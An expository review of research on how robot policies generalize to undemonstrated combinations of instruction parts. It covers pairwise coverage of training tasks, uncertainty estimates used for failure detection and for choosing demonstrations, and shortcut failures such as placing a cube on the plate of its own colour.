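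Wang and colleagues trained policies on 16 tasks in which each object-container, object-button and container-button pair appeared exactly once. These policies succeeded 78.2 percent of the time on the 48 undemonstrated tasks, compared with 78.6 percent for policies trained on all 64. The policies trained on 16 tasks must have used the button's name, because a policy that inferred the button from the object and container would have pressed the wrong button in every undemonstrated task.

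The paper supports its emphasis on pairs with a theorem, but the theorem does not explain this result. It bounds the change in a policy's loss between training and testing by *M*, the largest possible loss, times the sum of three distances. One of these compares how often the other parts of an instruction accompany a given object in training and in testing. If all 64 tasks are equally likely in testing, this distance is 1.875 for the four-task set and 1.5 for the 16-task set, so the bound is at least 1.5*M* in both cases. This gives no information, because the loss always lies between 0 and *M* and so can't change by more than *M*. The success on new tasks must depend on how the network uses the instruction, which the bound does not take into account.

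With a fixed budget, a smaller set also leaves more demonstrations for each task. A budget of 1,200 provides 75 for each of 16 tasks but fewer than 19 for each of 64. When the researchers compared the two at fixed budgets, training on the 16-task set worked better than training on all 64 if the budget was small or medium, and the difference shrank as the budget grew. Orthogonal sets also beat random ones when the researchers had only 16 or 32 demonstrations to improve a policy trained on four or six tasks.

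A motion planner produced the demonstrations for these experiments. In a further simulated test, the researchers recorded 30 human demonstrations of each of 9 tasks, out of 27. The policy's success rate was 13.0 percent on new tasks and 11.7 percent on demonstrated ones. It did no worse on new combinations, but it failed about seven times in eight on both groups, so this was a poor test of the design.

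### When the parts of an instruction interact

Which pairs the training data needs to cover depends on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to put one object into any container except the one that a second object would need later, so the right first move depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but used fewer different pairs of first object and final container. Success on new instructions fell, and the robot more often put the first object into the container that the second object needed.

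Showing a policy only the part of the instruction for its current step is a common way to prevent confusion. It worked well when the parts were independent, but here it removed the information about which container to avoid.

*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) reports a similar limit for lighting. Policies handled unseen combinations of a shadow's horizontal and vertical directions, but not unseen combinations of a light source's position and direction. The paper recommends checking that policies can handle unseen combinations of two factors before planning data collection on that assumption.

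### Choosing combinations on a real robot

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, compared ways of choosing combinations for a real arm. Each of their three tasks had two factors with four values, such as the colour and position of a bun. They matched the number of demonstrations and also the number of times a factor changed, since rearranging the scene takes effort too. The table gives success in percent with 100 demonstrations:

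| Combinations demonstrated | Bun | Pizza | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row and one column | 22.9 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Random | 37.5 | 50.0 | 47.9 |
| One column and two adjacent diagonals | 54.2 | 62.5 | 66.7 |

The first design would be enough for an additive model, but it did worst. The third design uses the column to vary the factor that policies tend to neglect, and the diagonals to pair each value with several others. With 100 demonstrations of the bun task, it also did much better than a design that spread them over all 16 combinations. The scores include demonstrated combinations, which favours designs that demonstrate more combinations, and each score is based on only 48 trials.

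### Estimating a robot policy's uncertainty

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty might warn of a failure before the robot acts, or show which demonstration to collect. Many recent policies generate movements by *flow matching*. They start from random numbers and change them step by step into a movement, while a network supplies the velocity of the change at each step. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and compare their velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂:

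score = average over steps of [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × |*v*₁ − *v*₂|².

Here *s* runs from 0 for pure noise to nearly 1 for a finished movement. The weight is 1 at *s* = 0.5 and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so late disagreements count most. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, was 72 percent, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative and 50 percent for guessing.

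Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate uncertainty from a single trained policy. They make four copies, add small random changes to the weights of each, and measure how much the predicted movements vary. Over twelve simulated tests, the chance that a failed run scored higher on this measure than a successful one averaged 87 percent and ranged from 64 to 96 percent.

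This method would not work in the two-feature problem of cows and camels. Independent random changes to the two weights alter the scores of all four combinations by the same average amount, whether or not those combinations appeared in training. The method's success with robots therefore depends on how large networks respond to such changes.

Römer and colleagues changed camera views, layouts and background objects, among other things, while Lee and Har changed the positions and appearance of objects and the scene around them. Neither paper tested missing combinations of instruction parts.

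Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, came closer. Their method measures how far an input lies from the training examples in a policy's internal features. With a single training example at distance *d*, the score is approximately

1 − exp(−*d*²/*ℓ*²),

where *ℓ* sets the scale. The score is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at distance *ℓ* and 0.98 at twice that distance.

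In one test, the policy received a familiar instruction in a familiar scene that did not contain the objects the instruction named. Scores based on the instruction or the images alone could not distinguish these cases from normal ones. Two scores based on features that combine all the inputs ranked an unfamiliar pairing above a normal one 93 percent and almost 100 percent of the time, and the two-policy score did so 97 percent of the time. These methods can therefore detect some new pairings of familiar inputs. But the instructions were impossible to carry out, so the test doesn't show whether the scores predict failure on a valid new task, such as putting a blue cube on a green plate for the first time.

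Unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce success. Mild image noise, for example, raised one of the scores but did not make the robot less successful. For ordinary starting positions within a task, the best score was higher for a failure than for a success only 61 percent of the time, and the two-policy score did so 55 percent of the time.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Römer and colleagues also use their score to decide what to demonstrate. They score many possible starting scenes, pick tasks at random while favoring uncertain ones, and request a demonstration from the most uncertain scene of each chosen task. After retraining, they score the scenes again. On three real tasks, this method reached 47 percent success with 150 demonstrations, compared with 39 percent for the best alternative.

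In a simulated comparison by Keller and colleagues, the final success rate after 75 requests was 65.7 percent with their best single-policy score, 61.9 percent with the two-policy score and 54.7 percent with random choice. But the number of demonstrations for each task predicted success across tasks at least as well as any of the scores did. The scores may therefore help mainly by finding tasks with few demonstrations, which an engineer with good records could do without them.

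One could first demonstrate an orthogonal set of combinations, then score the policy's uncertainty on the others and use the remaining demonstrations on the most uncertain ones. None of these studies tried this. It would work only if the policy's uncertainty were high where it fails, and robot policies often fail while appearing competent.

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained policies to put cubes on plates of the same colour, which covered four of the 16 possible pairs of cube and plate. With standard training of the whole model, three policies tested in simulation succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of trials with these pairs and 1 to 8 percent with the rest. A real robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colours and 9 of 60 with new pairs. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate.

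This can happen even when the factors are not fully confounded. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), each object appeared in three regions of the workspace during training, yet the success rate fell from 44 percent on familiar pairings of object and region to 0 percent on new ones.

Such failures may look like competent work on a different task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 381 runs of one policy under changed instructions or scenes. The robot followed a behaviour from training in 69 percent of the runs and moved incoherently in only 4 percent. A policy may fail this way even when its internal features encode the new instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked simulated policies for a different object in a familiar scene. The policies still went for the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3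 percent of trials, although a simple classifier could read the requested object from their internal features.

A second policy may well make the same mistake. When Qi and colleagues trained six kinds of policy on fully confounded factors, colour had the strongest or joint strongest influence in all six. If two policies both move the blue cube to the blue plate, they disagree little, like members of an image ensemble that share a shortcut. A method that chooses demonstrations by disagreement would then pick a different combination to demonstrate next.

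Pairwise coverage avoids this problem because it does not depend on the policy's own estimate. Demonstrations can also target a suspected shortcut. Chen and colleagues collected examples in which the same instruction required different movements in visibly different layouts. With 400 demonstrations in each case, success at new positions on a real arm rose from 3 in 40 trials to 35 in 40.

An engineer can also run the policy on combinations that nobody has demonstrated. For the cubes and plates, Yang and colleagues ran only five trials of each new pair, and the policy failed in 51 of the 60 attempts. Such trials take time and supervision, but they reveal confident errors and show where a demonstration would help.
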